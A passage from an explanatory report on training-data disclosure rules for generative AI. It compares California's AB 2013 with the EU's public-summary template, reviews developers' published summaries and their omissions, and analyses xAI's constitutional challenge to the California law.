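8. whether they include aggregate consumer information, which describes groups of consumers and not individuals
9. whether the developer cleaned, processed or otherwise modified the datasets, and for what purpose
10. when the data was collected, and whether collection is still going on
11. when the developer first used the datasets
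12. whether the developer used, or continuously uses, synthetic data generation

Half of these items start with "whether", and a developer can answer most of those with one word. The answers are also predictable for a large language model, since almost any big collection of web pages contains copyrighted text and personal information. The sources, numbers and dates are more informative, but their value depends on how much detail a "high-level summary" needs. Crowell & Moring's *California's AB 2013 Requires Generative AI Data Disclosure by January 1, 2026* (2025) notes that the law doesn't define the term. A developer might argue that "trained on a large corpus of internet text and images" is enough. The law also doesn't define "data point", so one company could count tokens and another web pages, and the same dataset might contain a trillion data points or a billion.

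AB 2013 is broader than the EU rule in one respect. Its definition of training includes testing and validating a system, so developers should arguably document the datasets they use for tests as well as those the model learned from.

The law defines synthetic data generation as a process in which "seed data are used to create artificial data" that must have "some of the statistical characteristics of the seed data". This definition fits an older use of the term well. For example, a hospital might produce a table of invented patients whose ages and illnesses follow the same pattern as those of its real patients, so that researchers can use the table without seeing anyone's records.

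California's definition is harder to apply to language models. A rewritten web page resembles its source and probably qualifies. The seed for Microsoft's synthetic textbooks was arguably just a topic, and a few words have hardly any statistical characteristics to preserve. A grading model that only scores answers creates no artificial data of this kind, so the definition seems to leave out AI feedback, which the Commission expressly includes. Conversely, if ordinary statistical software produced the hospital's table, the table would be synthetic data in California but not under the EU template, which covers only the output of AI models.

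Answering yes is enough to satisfy item 12. Developers can choose whether to explain what they needed the synthetic data for, and they never have to name the model that generated it. Item 9 partly makes up for this, because developers that used AI to clean their data must disclose the cleaning and its purpose. The EU template doesn't include that requirement.

The law exempts systems whose sole purpose is to help ensure security and integrity, systems whose sole purpose is to operate aircraft in the national airspace, and systems developed for national security, military or defence purposes that only a federal body can use. It also defines a developer as someone who makes a system for members of the public, a group that excludes a hospital's medical staff. If only medical staff used the diagnostic model that supporters of AB 2013 gave as an example, its maker would apparently not have to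 disclose anything.

Crowell & Moring also note that the law has no exemption for trade secrets. An earlier draft made an allowance for older systems with incomplete records, but the final text does not.

AB 2013 names no enforcement agency and sets no penalty. Enforcement would likely come through California's Unfair Competition Law, which lets the attorney general and local prosecutors sue a business over any unlawful practice. A court can order the business to comply and impose a civil penalty of up to $2,500 for each violation. Private individuals can sue only if the practice cost them money or property, which would be hard to prove for a missing summary. The total penalty would depend on what counts as one violation. A $2,500 penalty for one missing document would be trivial for an AI company, but if each Californian who used the system counted as a violation, the total could reach billions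 of dollars. Courts have counted violations differently in other cases, so developers can't easily predict the penalty for ignoring the law.

### The two laws side by side

| | EU template | AB 2013 |
|---|---|---|
| Who has to publish | Developers of general-purpose AI models on the EU market | Anyone who makes or substantially modifies a generative AI system for public use in California |
| Older models | Summary due by 2 August 2027; gaps allowed with reasons | Covered if released since 1 January 2022; no allowance for gaps |
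| Amount of data | One of three bands for each type of content | Number of data points, in general ranges |
| Public datasets | Name and link if above 3% of public data of that type | Sources or owners, at a "high level" |
| Scraped websites | Top 10% of domains; fewer for small companies | No list |
| Licensed data | Yes or no, and type of content | Yes or no |
| Personal data | Whether user data was used, and from which products | Whether the data includes personal information |
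| Cleaning of data | Only opt-outs and removal of illegal content | Whether any took place, and why |
| Meaning of "synthetic" | Output of another AI model, used directly for training | Artificial data with some statistical characteristics of seed data |
| Questions on synthetic data | Yes or no, type of content, generator models | Yes or no; purpose optional |
| Updates | Every six months if new training data requires it, or sooner | Before each release or substantial modification |
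| Maximum penalty | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | None in the law itself; probably $2,500 per violation under the Unfair Competition Law |

The EU template is more useful than California's law for learning about synthetic data, because developers that follow it must name the models they used to generate that data. California's law covers more companies, including many that only adapt other developers' models, but it yields less information from each.

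### Rules and proposals elsewhere

Japan has come closest to following them. On 25 August 2026 its government adopted a code for generative AI companies, which Jiji Press' *Japan Govt Urges AI Firms to Disclose Learning Data* (2026) describes as not legally binding. Companies that accept the code either follow each principle or explain publicly why they don't. Under the first principle, they publish an outline of their models, training data and crawlers. The outline should also state whether they use synthetic data and for what purpose, according to the Cabinet Office's *Principles-Code for Protection of intellectual property and transparency*, a list of disclosure items with sample answers that officials prepared for the public consultation. The sample answer for synthetic data is "Uses synthetic data/enhanced security", so officials evidently did not expect much detail.

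The other two principles go further than either law by letting outsiders ask whether a particular web address was in the training data. A rightholder can ask if they are in a legal dispute with the company or preparing for one, and a user can ask if they notice that a model's output resembles someone else's work. 春夏冬 (2026), in *生成AIの知財コード、届け出初日は5社 Googleは学習データの個別照会を実施せず*, reported that five companies filed on 26 October, when the government began accepting filings. Google refused both kinds of request. It argued that a model does not store the addresses it learned from, that Google has no reliable way to tell outsiders whether it used a given address, and that answering could expose trade secrets. The first argument concerns the model, not the company's records of what it collected, so the second matters more. SB Intuitions, a Japanese developer, agreed to answer within limits it considers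 reasonable. The government does not review the filings.

The Canadian government's consultation on AI transparency closed on 22 September 2026. Law professor Geist's submission, *An AI Transparency Act for Canada* (2026), recommended a law requiring transparency about the works in training data. In Britain, more than 10,000 people signed Phelan's petition for a similar duty, *Protect creators' rights*. The British government replied on 27 August 2026 that it was reviewing best practice and had not decided whether to legislate. It said it would change copyright law only if confident that the changes were workable and would support both creators and the AI industry.

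Members of the US Congress have introduced two bills. The TRAIN Act would give copyright owners a legal procedure for finding out whether a developer had used their work, according to IP Update's *TRAIN Act targets transparency in generative AI training practices* (2026). Owners would first have to suspect such use, and developers would have no routine duty to publish anything. The CLEAR Act would require developers to report the copyrighted works they trained on. IPWatchdog's *CLEAR Act Would Establish Notice Requirements for Copyrighted Works in AI Training* (2026) reports that owners could sue developers that failed to do so. Developers would send the notices to the Copyright Office at least 30 days before a new model's commercial release, and the notices would go into a searchable public database, according to the training company AI CERTs. Neither bill has become law. The CLEAR Act went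 to the Senate Judiciary Committee, which had not scheduled a hearing by mid-May 2026.

The European Parliament's *REPORT on copyright and generative artificial intelligence* (2026), which its legal affairs committee put before the full Parliament in February, calls for an itemised list of every copyrighted work used in training. This would go well beyond the EU's own template, and SCL's *MEPs issue report on copyright and AI* comments that it "doesn't sound entirely realistic". A developer could list the web addresses it collected if it kept the records. Matching those addresses to works and owners would be much harder, because copyright in Europe arises without registration and no complete register exists. The CLEAR Act would avoid some of this difficulty by focusing on registered works.

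The full Parliament adopted its resolution on 10 March 2026. According to the summary in the European Parliament's *Copyright and generative artificial intelligence*, Parliament also asked for a legal presumption against developers that aren't fully transparent. A court would assume that such a developer had used a rightholder's work unless the developer proved otherwise. This could put more pressure on developers than a fine, since an incomplete disclosure would weaken their position in every copyright case. But the resolution does not bind the European Commission, which alone can propose EU laws. The Commission accepted neither the list nor the presumption in its reply, *Follow-up to the European Parliament non-legislative resolution on copyright* (2026). It promised to monitor how the template works, revise it if necessary and "explore the need for complementary mechanisms" to help rightholders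 get information.

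## What have developers disclosed so far?

The EU's requirement that developers publish training-data summaries took effect on 2 August 2025. OpenAI released GPT-5 five days later, Google released Gemini 3 in November, and Mistral released its 3-series models around the start of December. None of the three companies published a completed template with its model. Each instead included a sentence or short paragraph in the model's documentation, which Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* (2025) quotes. OpenAI listed public information from the internet, information from partners, and information that users, trainers and researchers provide or generate.

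### The first five documents

Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, describe the first systematic search for completed templates. The EU keeps no public register of them, so the researchers used search engines and AI search tools, then manually checked model repositories, companies' legal pages and technical reports. They looked first for summaries from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Mistral and xAI, and had found none by January 2026. They then found four from smaller developers through an index of open-source models. The fifth document they found was a "data summary card" that Microsoft had posted with Phi-4. It looked like the template, but Microsoft didn't present it as the legally required summary.

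The researchers broke the template down into 242 checks, such as whether the developer gives its name and whether it gives contact details. They scored each check 1 for a sufficient answer, 0.5 for a partial one and 0 for a missing or unclear one, and gave important questions more weight. One researcher scored each document and another verified the scores. They combined the results into two percentages, one for transparency and one for usefulness. Transparency covers whether the information is clear, complete, consistent and correct, and usefulness covers whether people can find and understand it.

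| Model | Developer | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus | Swiss AI Initiative | 92.9% | 97.1% |
| Bielik v3 11B Instruct | SpeakLeash, an open collaboration | 88.0% | 71.1% |
| Bria 3.2 | Bria AI | 87.0% | 94.7% |
| SmolLM3-3B | Hugging Face | 82.5% | 86.0% |
| Phi-4 | Microsoft | 33.3% | 24.5% |

Microsoft's card scored 3.7% for transparency on public datasets and zero on scraped data and user data. Asked whether it had used public data, Microsoft wrote that it follows the laws on personal information. It had already published Phi-4's whole pre-training mix, so it clearly had the information but left it out of the form. It may not have been trying to comply yet, because the summary for a model that old isn't due until August 2027.

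The scores measure how well a developer filled in the form, not how much a reader learns about the data. Bria AI got full marks for its data sources without saying much about them, because it trained only on licensed material, about which the Commission asks very little. The researchers also chose the weights themselves, counted optional fields as compulsory, and didn't test the scheme with rightholders or developers. Gahntz had helped draft the 2024 proposal for a more demanding EU form. A difference of a few points between two summaries therefore means little, and a low grade doesn't establish that a developer broke the law.

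In the later article *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency*, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) argue that if small teams can complete the form, well-funded companies can too. That is fair about the work involved, but the form was easier for the small teams to complete. Maynard reports in *What the EU AI Act's Training-Data Summaries Do and Don't Reveal* that Hugging Face and the Swiss AI Initiative answered no to the questions on crawling, commercial licences and user data, so they never had to decide whether to publish a list of scraped websites.

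### Publication around the start of enforcement

In July 2026, Maynard's public dataset of the summaries covered eleven models from seven developers, which by then included Google, Meta and OpenAI. The AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin, where Blankvoort and Pandit did their study, has kept counting since. Its *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) reports that the lab had found 39 summaries by 7 August, five days after the AI Office gained the power to impose fines. The lab's tracking page, *GPAI Training Transparency*, listed 80 by early December.

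Some of this increase comes from better searching. Maynard found six more summaries on a second attempt. The lab's researchers complain that they came across several companies' pages almost by accident. OpenAI links its summaries from a general help page, *EU AI Act*, between advice on prohibited uses and advice on labelling AI-generated content. Still, the dates on the documents suggest that the threat of fines mattered more than the duty to publish. Google's summary for Gemini 3 Pro was due when the model reached the EU market in November 2025, but its first version is dated 2 July 2026. xAI's first summary for Grok 4.5 is dated 8 July and was on time, since the model reached the EU market on 14 July.

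### OpenAI's summary for GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) was also on time. The company dated it 2 September, the day before it put the model on the EU market. OpenAI says the seven-page summary also covers later releases of the same model.

OpenAI ticked the top size band for every type of data: more than 10 trillion tokens of text, more than a billion images, and more than a million hours each of audio and video. Maynard points out that SmolLM3, a small open model, falls into the same band for text as GPT-5.5.

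OpenAI used public datasets of text, images, audio and video, but it named only one, Common Crawl, and only as a source of text. It didn't state which snapshots it used, so a newspaper that opted out can't tell whether OpenAI took a copy made before or after it did so. Developers must name any dataset that passes a 3% limit. If no image dataset did, OpenAI must have used at least 34 of them, all fairly similar in size, and the same goes for audio and video. This is possible, but it would be surprising for all three media.

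The template asks a yes-or-no question about commercial licences. OpenAI added a box marked "Other" and ticked it, explaining that it enters into "broad partnerships", which may include the right to display a partner's content in its products, access to private archives, or both. This answer doesn't establish whether OpenAI paid any publisher for training. OpenAI's reason may be legal, since a company that argues in court that it needs no licence to train on public text is unlikely to want to call its contracts training licences. OpenAI also acquired private datasets from other suppliers, but named none and described them only as covering "a diverse set of domains and contexts".

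OpenAI named its crawler, GPTBot, which websites can block through robots.txt, the file that tells crawlers what they may collect. It stated that GPTBot isn't designed to get around paywalls or reach password-protected pages. OpenAI also applies GPTBot opt-outs to the public web datasets it uses where it can, so a publisher that blocks GPTBot has some reason to expect the block to affect OpenAI's use of copies of its pages in Common Crawl too. OpenAI also takes account of a US government list of piracy sites when deciding which domains to exclude.

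The collection period runs from about March 2013 to May 2026. OpenAI was founded in 2015, so the earliest pages must come from someone else's crawl.

OpenAI named no websites in the field where a large company has to list the 10% of domains it scraped most heavily. It listed categories instead, such as technical repositories, legal and government resources, document-sharing services, "region-specific portals" and "community and general-interest sites". This is the biggest gap in the document, because the last category could include almost any website.

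OpenAI answered that it had not trained GPT-6 Astra on people's interactions with that model, but had trained it on interactions with its other products, naming ChatGPT and Codex, its coding tool. Both answers can be true, because the public could hardly have talked to GPT-6 Astra before its release. But ChatGPT conversations are conversations with OpenAI's earlier models, so someone who read only the first answer would wrongly conclude that OpenAI doesn't train on chats. It may do so unless the user has opted out.

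OpenAI filled the remaining fields in general terms. It said that professionals created examples of office work and that its measures against illegal content "may include" keyword rules, automated classifiers and matching against known files. Readers learn much more from the whole summary than from the one sentence about GPT-5, particularly about crawling and user data, but rightholders learn almost nothing about whether OpenAI used a particular work.

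### The other large developers

All six companies that had published nothing in January 2026 now have summaries for at least some models, and so does Microsoft. The table uses the AI Accountability Lab's lists as they stood in early December. Grades run from A+ to F.

| Developer | Summaries found | Models with none found | Transparency | Usefulness | Notable features |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 7 | 4 | C+ | D+ | Names Common Crawl; unclear answer on licensing |
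| Anthropic | 9 | 6 | C to C+ | D+ | Separate summaries for models in the same family |
| Google | 2 | 14 | C+ | C | One document for a whole family; no dataset named |
| Meta | 3 | 0 | C | D+ | Yes to both questions on user data |
| Microsoft | 20 | 1 | D to C+ | F to C | Includes old models not due until 2027 |
| Mistral | 5 | 2 | C | C | Had not named its crawler by August |
| xAI | 2 | 0 | C to C+ | C | No mention of removing child abuse images, as of August |

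The lab is still grading 14 of these documents, 12 of them from Microsoft.

The number of missing summaries depends on what counts as a separate model. Google's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026) covers "the Gemini 3 Pro family", including the image model and several faster, cheaper versions. Google includes Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite in that family, but the lab counts its summary as missing. The lab objects that models in a family can be trained very differently, so a shared document doesn't show which data went into which model. OpenAI published a summary for GPT-5.6 Luna but not for GPT-5.6 Sol. The lab concedes that one summary might be enough for both if Sol is built on Luna and trained in much the same way, but it plans to treat such models as separate in future.

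Anthropic's missing summaries follow a clearer pattern. The lab found no summary for six Claude models numbered 4.1 to 4.6, but it found summaries for Opus 4.7 and most later models. Anthropic seems to have started with its newer models and not added summaries for the older ones.

Google's answers on data sources are even less specific than OpenAI's. In the field for large public datasets, Google described data from "educational, government, legal, and research sectors" but named no datasets. It gave nearly the same answer for the domains it had crawled, with a link to a page about its crawlers. For the collection period, it gave a knowledge cut-off of January 2025 but no start date. Google did state that it trains on users' chats with its Gemini apps. The AI Accountability Lab's *Gemma 4*, an evaluation of Google's summary for a model that anyone can download, found that the text hardly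 differs from the one for Gemini 3 Pro.

Meta's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), for its model Muse Spark, uses the same sentence about "multimodal content" to describe the text, images and video, audio, and acquired private datasets. Meta reported all of these as more than 10 trillion tokens, although the Commission asks for numbers of images and hours of sound. It referred readers to a web page about its crawlers instead of listing domains. But it was more direct than OpenAI in answering yes to the question on commercial licences and to both questions on user data, for which it named Facebook and Instagram as sources.

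Meta hasn't signed the part of the EU's voluntary Code of Practice that covers opt-outs from text and data mining, while OpenAI has, so signing doesn't predict whether a developer will answer plainly. xAI also published its summary for Grok 4.5 without signing the copyright commitments.

In August the AI Accountability Lab reported that no developer had named the websites it crawled. It gave the example of Reddit, which sued Anthropic in 2025 for allegedly scraping users' comments. Anthropic's summaries contain no information about scraped domains that would help settle the dispute. The lab also criticised wording that commits a company to little. Anthropic gave a date up to which it had collected "some data", and Microsoft wrote that it "may use" certain methods to filter out illegal content. Readers can't tell from this whether Microsoft filtered a particular model's data.

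Smaller European developers earned the best grades. Pleias, a French company, got an A+ for both transparency and usefulness. NVIDIA, which publishes far more about its data than most companies, got a B and a C+ for its newer Nemotron models. Companies that are open about their data evidently don't always fill in the EU's form. The lab could not find summaries for four of IBM's Granite models, even though IBM earned every available point on model building in the 2025 Transparency Index.

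In August the lab had found a summary from only one Chinese developer, MiniMax. ByteDance, Tencent and DeepSeek have since published theirs, and DeepSeek's is among the lowest-graded. The lab lists none from Alibaba or Moonshot.

### Statements under California's law

The disclosures under AB 2013 are much shorter. OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* covers all its systems together in five short paragraphs. The company uses public data, data from partners, users and trainers, and synthetic data. It puts the amount at "trillions of tokens". The data "may be protected by copyright" and "may include personal information", and OpenAI processes it with "a variety of techniques" to improve its models.

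These sentences touch on most of the law's twelve items but give little detail. OpenAI writes only that the data "may" include copyrighted works or personal information, so readers can't tell whether it does. OpenAI is more specific about dates. It reports that it began collecting data in about 2018, still collects it, and first used its datasets in 2021. But it published the training mix of GPT-3 in 2020, so the 2021 date presumably applies only to the newer systems that the law covers. The 2018 date also differs from the one in the EU summary, where the crawled material goes back to 2013. OpenAI may have counted only the data it collected itself in the California disclosure, but it doesn't explain the difference in either document.

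Anthropic's statement is longer, and Johnston, in *Why is Anthropic's training data disclosure AI-generated?*, calls it possibly the best among its peers but argues that it still fails to meet the law's minimum. Anthropic put the size of its datasets at "billions of tokens", while Meta had already trained Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens in 2024. Anthropic referred readers to its model documentation for the collection dates, but Johnston found none there for Claude Opus 4.7, the newest public model when he wrote. He also couldn't find when Anthropic first used its datasets, which AB 2013 requires developers to disclose.

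Johnston also lists apparent omissions. Anthropic had bought and scanned printed books on a large scale, and litigation had revealed that it downloaded pirated books, but its statement mentions only web data, data from commercial suppliers and similar sources. The scanned books are the stronger example, because Anthropic may not have used every pirated copy to train a model that the law covers.

Johnston's main claim, that an AI model wrote the statement, rests mainly on a detection tool that labelled the text 100% AI-generated. The tool's makers report one false alarm in 10,000 human texts. That rate doesn't make it 99.99% certain that a machine wrote the statement, as Johnston suggests it does, though the file's title does begin with "[DRAFT]". Whether anyone at Anthropic checked the statement against the company's records matters more than who or what wrote it.

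Johnston considers xAI's statement similarly vague. xAI published it while suing to have the law struck down. He doesn't discuss Google's.

California's law gives developers little reason to improve their disclosures. It doesn't provide a form with separate fields, so a company can omit something without leaving a visible blank. The EU template has such fields, so anyone can see that OpenAI listed categories where the Commission wanted domain names.

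### Explanations for the gaps

Blankvoort and colleagues report that in January 2026 Google and OpenAI told the news site Euractiv they were still working to understand the requirements. Mistral didn't reply. The two companies had some reason to be unsure, because the Commission published the template on 24 July 2025, nine days before the duty began. MLex's *EU's core data-disclosure requirement for AI models sparks confusion* reported uncertainty about how far the requirement to list the top 10% of domains extends. Even Blankvoort and colleagues struggled to work out what an ideal answer would look like in some of the template's fields, because the Commission had settled the final version in private.

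Unclear rules can explain why a summary is late or uneven, but not why Google named no public dataset, because the instruction to list large ones is clear enough.

Maynard attributes most of the summaries missing in July to the transition dates. Summaries for older models are not due until August 2027, so a list of who has published may only show who has released a new model. This explanation holds in many cases, but not for the models that critics complained about most. GPT-5, Gemini 3, Mistral's 3-series and Claude Fable 5, which Maynard names as Anthropic's flagship, all came out after 2 August 2025.

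Critics accuse the large developers of delaying deliberately. Blankvoort and colleagues wrote in March that companies were presumably exploiting the year in which the duty applied but the Commission couldn't enforce it. Open Future compared the situation to a game of chicken, with each company waiting for another to publish first. The number of summaries that appeared around August 2026 fits this charge well. But delay can't be the whole explanation, because the companies still left out the domains when they published, even after a year to prepare.

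The risk of lawsuits better explains that gap. Blankvoort and colleagues say developers became secretive partly to avoid liability. A list of domains would provide evidence to any publisher that had opted out. The AI Accountability Lab noticed that the summaries mention none of the data sources involved in current lawsuits over AI training.

Open Future suggests another motive for withholding domain lists. It believes that all the big developers pre-train on nearly the same material: everything public they can get. If so, their lists would be almost identical and reveal no trade secrets, but would make the scale of the collecting impossible to ignore. Nobody can test this until developers publish the lists.

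In *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide*, Orr (2026) doubts that listing the contents of datasets would be enough, because the practices, standards and reasoning behind AI systems would stay hidden.

### The AI Office's response

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its enforcement powers took effect, according to Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents AI developers, had found the office very cooperative before then. The office also opened channels for complaints, whistleblowers, and companies that build on other developers' models. A newspaper that gets no answer from a developer can therefore complain to the office.

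Some of the requests dealt with security and safety. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that the office separately asked more than 30 AI companies how they comply with EU copyright rules. Henna Virkkunen, the technology commissioner, told Euractiv that the Commission had contacted developers that hadn't published the training-data form or hadn't answered earlier informal questions about copyright, but she didn't name them.

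Companies have to answer a formal request from the Commission. If a company doesn't, the Commission can send a second request, and a company that ignores that too risks a fine.

Virkkunen's description covers developers that published nothing or didn't respond. It is less clear what the AI Office will do about companies such as OpenAI and Google, which published summaries but left out the names the template calls for. In early December, the AI Accountability Lab said the office was still investigating the summaries.

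## Can a government compel developers to reveal trade secrets?

A trade secret loses its legal protection once it stops being secret. Anyone can then use the information, and no court can make it secret again. The owner of a trade secret can act only against people who get the information improperly, for example by theft or by breaking a promise of confidence. A patent owner, by contrast, publishes an invention and in return can stop others from using it for about twenty years.

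A training set can involve a trade secret even if every page in it is on the open web, because the secret may be which pages the developer chose. In *Plaintiff X.AI LLC's Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026), xAI argues that developers spend heavily on finding good data, especially from sources that rivals aren't using, because unusual data lets a model respond in unusual ways. CAIDP objects that xAI is claiming secrecy for personal data and copyrighted works that it obtained from other people. That may be unfair to those people, but it doesn't defeat the claim, since a company's customer list can be a trade secret even though the company doesn't own its customers.

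xAI sued California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, on 29 December 2025, three days before AB 2013 took effect. On 16 January it asked for a preliminary injunction, an order that would have stopped California from enforcing the law while the case went on. Judge Jesus Bernal of the federal district court refused in a ruling dated 4 March 2026. xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, which heard the case on 18 November. Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*, found no published decision as of 28 November.

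### Taking property without compensation

The Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution requires the government to pay when it takes private property for public use. Most disputes concern land, but the Supreme Court held in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) that a trade secret can be property too. xAI cites that case and argues that California takes its secrets without offering payment.

xAI makes the argument in two ways. It calls AB 2013 a "per se" taking, meaning that the government seizes property or ends the owner's right to keep others out, and owes payment however good its reasons are. Publication arguably does this to a trade secret, which has no value once others can use it. xAI also calls the law a "regulatory" taking, meaning a rule that burdens property so heavily that it amounts to a seizure. Here courts weigh the economic loss, the nature of the rule and what the owner could reasonably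 have expected. xAI says California protected such secrets until recently. That is more persuasive for models it trained before the state passed AB 2013 in September 2024 than for later ones, which it built knowing that it would have to describe the data.

California answered that AB 2013 does not require companies to disclose trade secrets, according to MLex's *California opposes xAI's injunction against AI data disclosure law* (2026). In the appeal, the state's lawyers added that the law requires only high-level descriptions and that xAI has not identified a specific secret it would have to publish.

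Bernal accepted that datasets and details about them could "hypothetically" be trade secrets. But he found xAI unlikely to win on this claim because its complaint was "generalized" and "abstract", as Chambers' *Trade Secrets 2026* (2026) reports. He left open whether a better-documented claim could succeed. xAI could still try to make one without revealing its secrets publicly, because courts can accept descriptions of them under seal.

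### Compelled speech

The First Amendment limits the government's power to make people speak as well as to silence them. A law that makes a company publish facts about its product therefore regulates speech, and whether a court upholds it often depends on how strictly the court reviews it. Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026) describe three standards of review in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws*.

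| Standard | What the law has to satisfy | Who favours it for AB 2013 |
|---|---|---|
| Strict scrutiny | It serves a compelling interest and is narrowly tailored to it | xAI |
| Intermediate scrutiny, from *Central Hudson* (1980) | It directly advances a substantial interest and goes no further than necessary | Judge Bernal |
| *Zauderer* review (1985) | The disclosure is factual and uncontroversial, reasonably related to a substantial interest, and not unduly burdensome | California and its supporters |

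Laws rarely survive strict scrutiny, while most disclosure laws survive *Zauderer* review. Both of the easier standards apply only to commercial speech, which, narrowly defined, is speech that proposes a sale, such as an advertisement. A training-data summary doesn't propose a sale, so the two sides disagree about whether it counts as commercial speech.

Bernal decided that it probably does, because the summary helps people choose between AI models on the market. The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026), a post on a law professors' blog, reproduces this part of his ruling. His example was someone who wants to know whether a model was trained on certain medical data before relying on it. xAI had argued that California really wanted to influence the opinions xAI's models express by targeting biased data. Bernal replied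 that the language about bias came from a supporter of the bill, the California Labor Federation, and that nothing in the law regulates a model's output.

xAI's best precedent comes from another of Musk's companies, X Corp., which runs the social network X. In 2024 the Ninth Circuit blocked a California law that made social media companies report how they handle hate speech, misinformation and similar content. In a passage quoted by The Volokh Conspiracy, the judges explained that a company's view on whether a particular post is hate speech remains protected opinion even when the company writes it into a policy. Otherwise, they warned, almost anything a state made a business disclose about its activities would count as commercial speech.

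California has a good answer to this comparison. The date a developer collected its data is a fact, and stating it doesn't require the developer to take a position on anything. Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology compare the summary to an ingredient label. They also rely on *Stolfi*, a 2025 case about drug-price reports in which the Ninth Circuit treated speech as commercial if it communicates the terms of an actual or potential transaction. In a March brief to the Supreme Court, xAI (2026) argued that the Ninth Circuit's approach has no limiting principle. Judge Danielle Forrest raised a similar concern at the November hearing, when she asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information ends. Her question is harder to answer because AB 2013's list of twelve topics is open-ended.

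After deciding that the summaries were commercial speech, Bernal had to choose between the two easier standards. He was inclined to see the disclosures as factual and uncontroversial, but he chose intermediate scrutiny because, he noted, the Supreme Court has seldom used *Zauderer* outside cases about misleading advertising. Sokhansanj and Arnold call this a more searching review than courts have traditionally given to disclosure laws.

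Under intermediate scrutiny, the state has to show that the disclosures are useful. xAI argues that consumers care about how well a model performs and that only competitors would study its training data. Bernal wrote that it "strains credulity" to suggest that no consumer could use the information. But he thought later evidence might show that general summaries do little to help people with important decisions, or that California was asking for more than it needed. He concluded that xAI had "a distinct possibility" of winning but had not shown that it was likely to.

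According to MLex's *California training data disclosure law unconstitutional, xAI tells US appeals court* (2026), xAI argues in its reply that Bernal accepted that "consumer curiosity" isn't a sufficient reason for the law, then refused the injunction by speculating that California might later find a better reason. This is probably xAI's best point, because the state has to justify the law under this standard, so a lack of evidence should arguably count against the state. California says its interest goes beyond curiosity, because the summaries help people compare systems and identify possible sources of a model's biases or limitations.

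California's two defences are hard to combine. To defeat the takings claim, the state argues that the summaries are too general to reveal trade secrets, but to justify compelling speech, it must show they are specific enough to be useful. OpenAI's statement that its data "may include personal information", for example, is general enough to reveal no secrets, but it helps almost nobody.

xAI has the opposite problem, since it claims that the same summary would give its rivals a roadmap and tell its customers next to nothing. It explains this by saying that rivals have the skill and motivation to use the details. But some customers have engineers who could use them too.

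### Vagueness

The Fourteenth Amendment's guarantee of due process requires laws to give people fair notice of what they must do. Without fair notice, officials could decide case by case whom to punish. xAI says nobody can tell from AB 2013 which systems and datasets it covers or how much detail it requires, so a cautious developer has to disclose too much.

Bernal conceded that "high-level summary" is not very clear on its own, but found that the list of topics explains it precisely enough. He noted that xAI had used the word "dataset" throughout its complaint with no apparent difficulty. He also held that a list can be open-ended without being vague, because courts have upheld laws that contain no list at all. He did not decide whether data used in "development" differs from "training" data. He also declined to answer xAI's question about whether it must describe systems it licenses from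 others, because the company hadn't shown that it had any such systems.

The vagueness claim weakens the takings claim. If nobody knows how much detail the law requires, xAI will find it hard to prove that the law forces it to reveal a particular secret. Developers also haven't responded to the uncertainty by disclosing too much, judging by the vague statements from OpenAI and xAI itself.

### What the ruling settled, and what the appeal could change

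Bernal's refusal means that developers have to comply with AB 2013 for now, but Mondaq's *When Courts Become the Regulator* emphasises that it does not mean the law is constitutional. To get a preliminary injunction, a company normally has to show that it is likely to win and that it would suffer serious harm in the meantime. Bernal found that xAI had not shown it was likely to win. He has since paused his own court's proceedings until the appeal is over. If xAI loses the appeal, it can still return to him with evidence and try to win the case, but winning then would not protect any secret it had already published.

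If the Ninth Circuit upholds the refusal, the effect on other laws will depend on its reasoning. A ruling based on *Zauderer* would make most factual disclosure laws fairly safe. If the court applies intermediate scrutiny, AB 2013 could survive, but companies would have stronger grounds to challenge other laws and could delay them for years. If xAI wins on takings or vagueness, the ruling would probably affect mainly AB 2013, according to Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws*.

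A ruling that applied strict scrutiny would be much more serious for other states. According to Transformer, it could undermine California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. The Ninth Circuit's decisions don't bind federal courts in New York or Illinois, but judges there could adopt its reasoning. Some supporters of AB 2013 expect California to win but are campaigning anyway because a loss would do so much damage.

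SB 53 may be harder to defend than AB 2013 because it requires developers of frontier models to publish safety frameworks and information about their risk assessments, and assessing risk involves judgement. Sokhansanj and Arnold describe a case in which the Ninth Circuit blocked another California law partly because it made online services give opinions on risks to children. They advise legislators to ask for facts rather than judgements. But in the X Corp. case, the court suggested that a state could make a company disclose its existing policies, which would cover at least some safety frameworks.

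The Ninth Circuit recently made a roughly similar distinction in a case about climate reports. It let California require companies to report greenhouse gas emissions from their own operations and purchased energy, but temporarily blocked the rules on indirect emissions and climate-related financial risk, according to Law360's *9th Circ. Pauses Some Calif. Climate Disclosure Requirements*. A training-data summary is more like a company's report on its own emissions than a forecast of financial risk.

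### The EU's compromise

The EU AI Act's preamble requires the public summary of training data to take account of trade secrets, so the European Commission asks for less detail about the sources it considered more sensitive. It asks developers to name large public datasets, which any rival can download anyway, but accepts very general answers about most licensed and private data.

In the EU, the AI Office can also require a developer to provide details that the public summary leaves out, and the AI Act obliges officials to protect trade secrets they receive. A regulator could therefore examine a dataset without showing it to the developer's competitors. AB 2013 has no confidential option, and developers must post everything it requires them to disclose on their websites, where competitors can read it.

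The drawback for the public is that the compromise allows the briefest descriptions for licensed and private collections, which outsiders know least about, while they can already inspect the public datasets. Even with this compromise, the largest developers haven't filled in the whole form and have omitted the list of domains they scraped.

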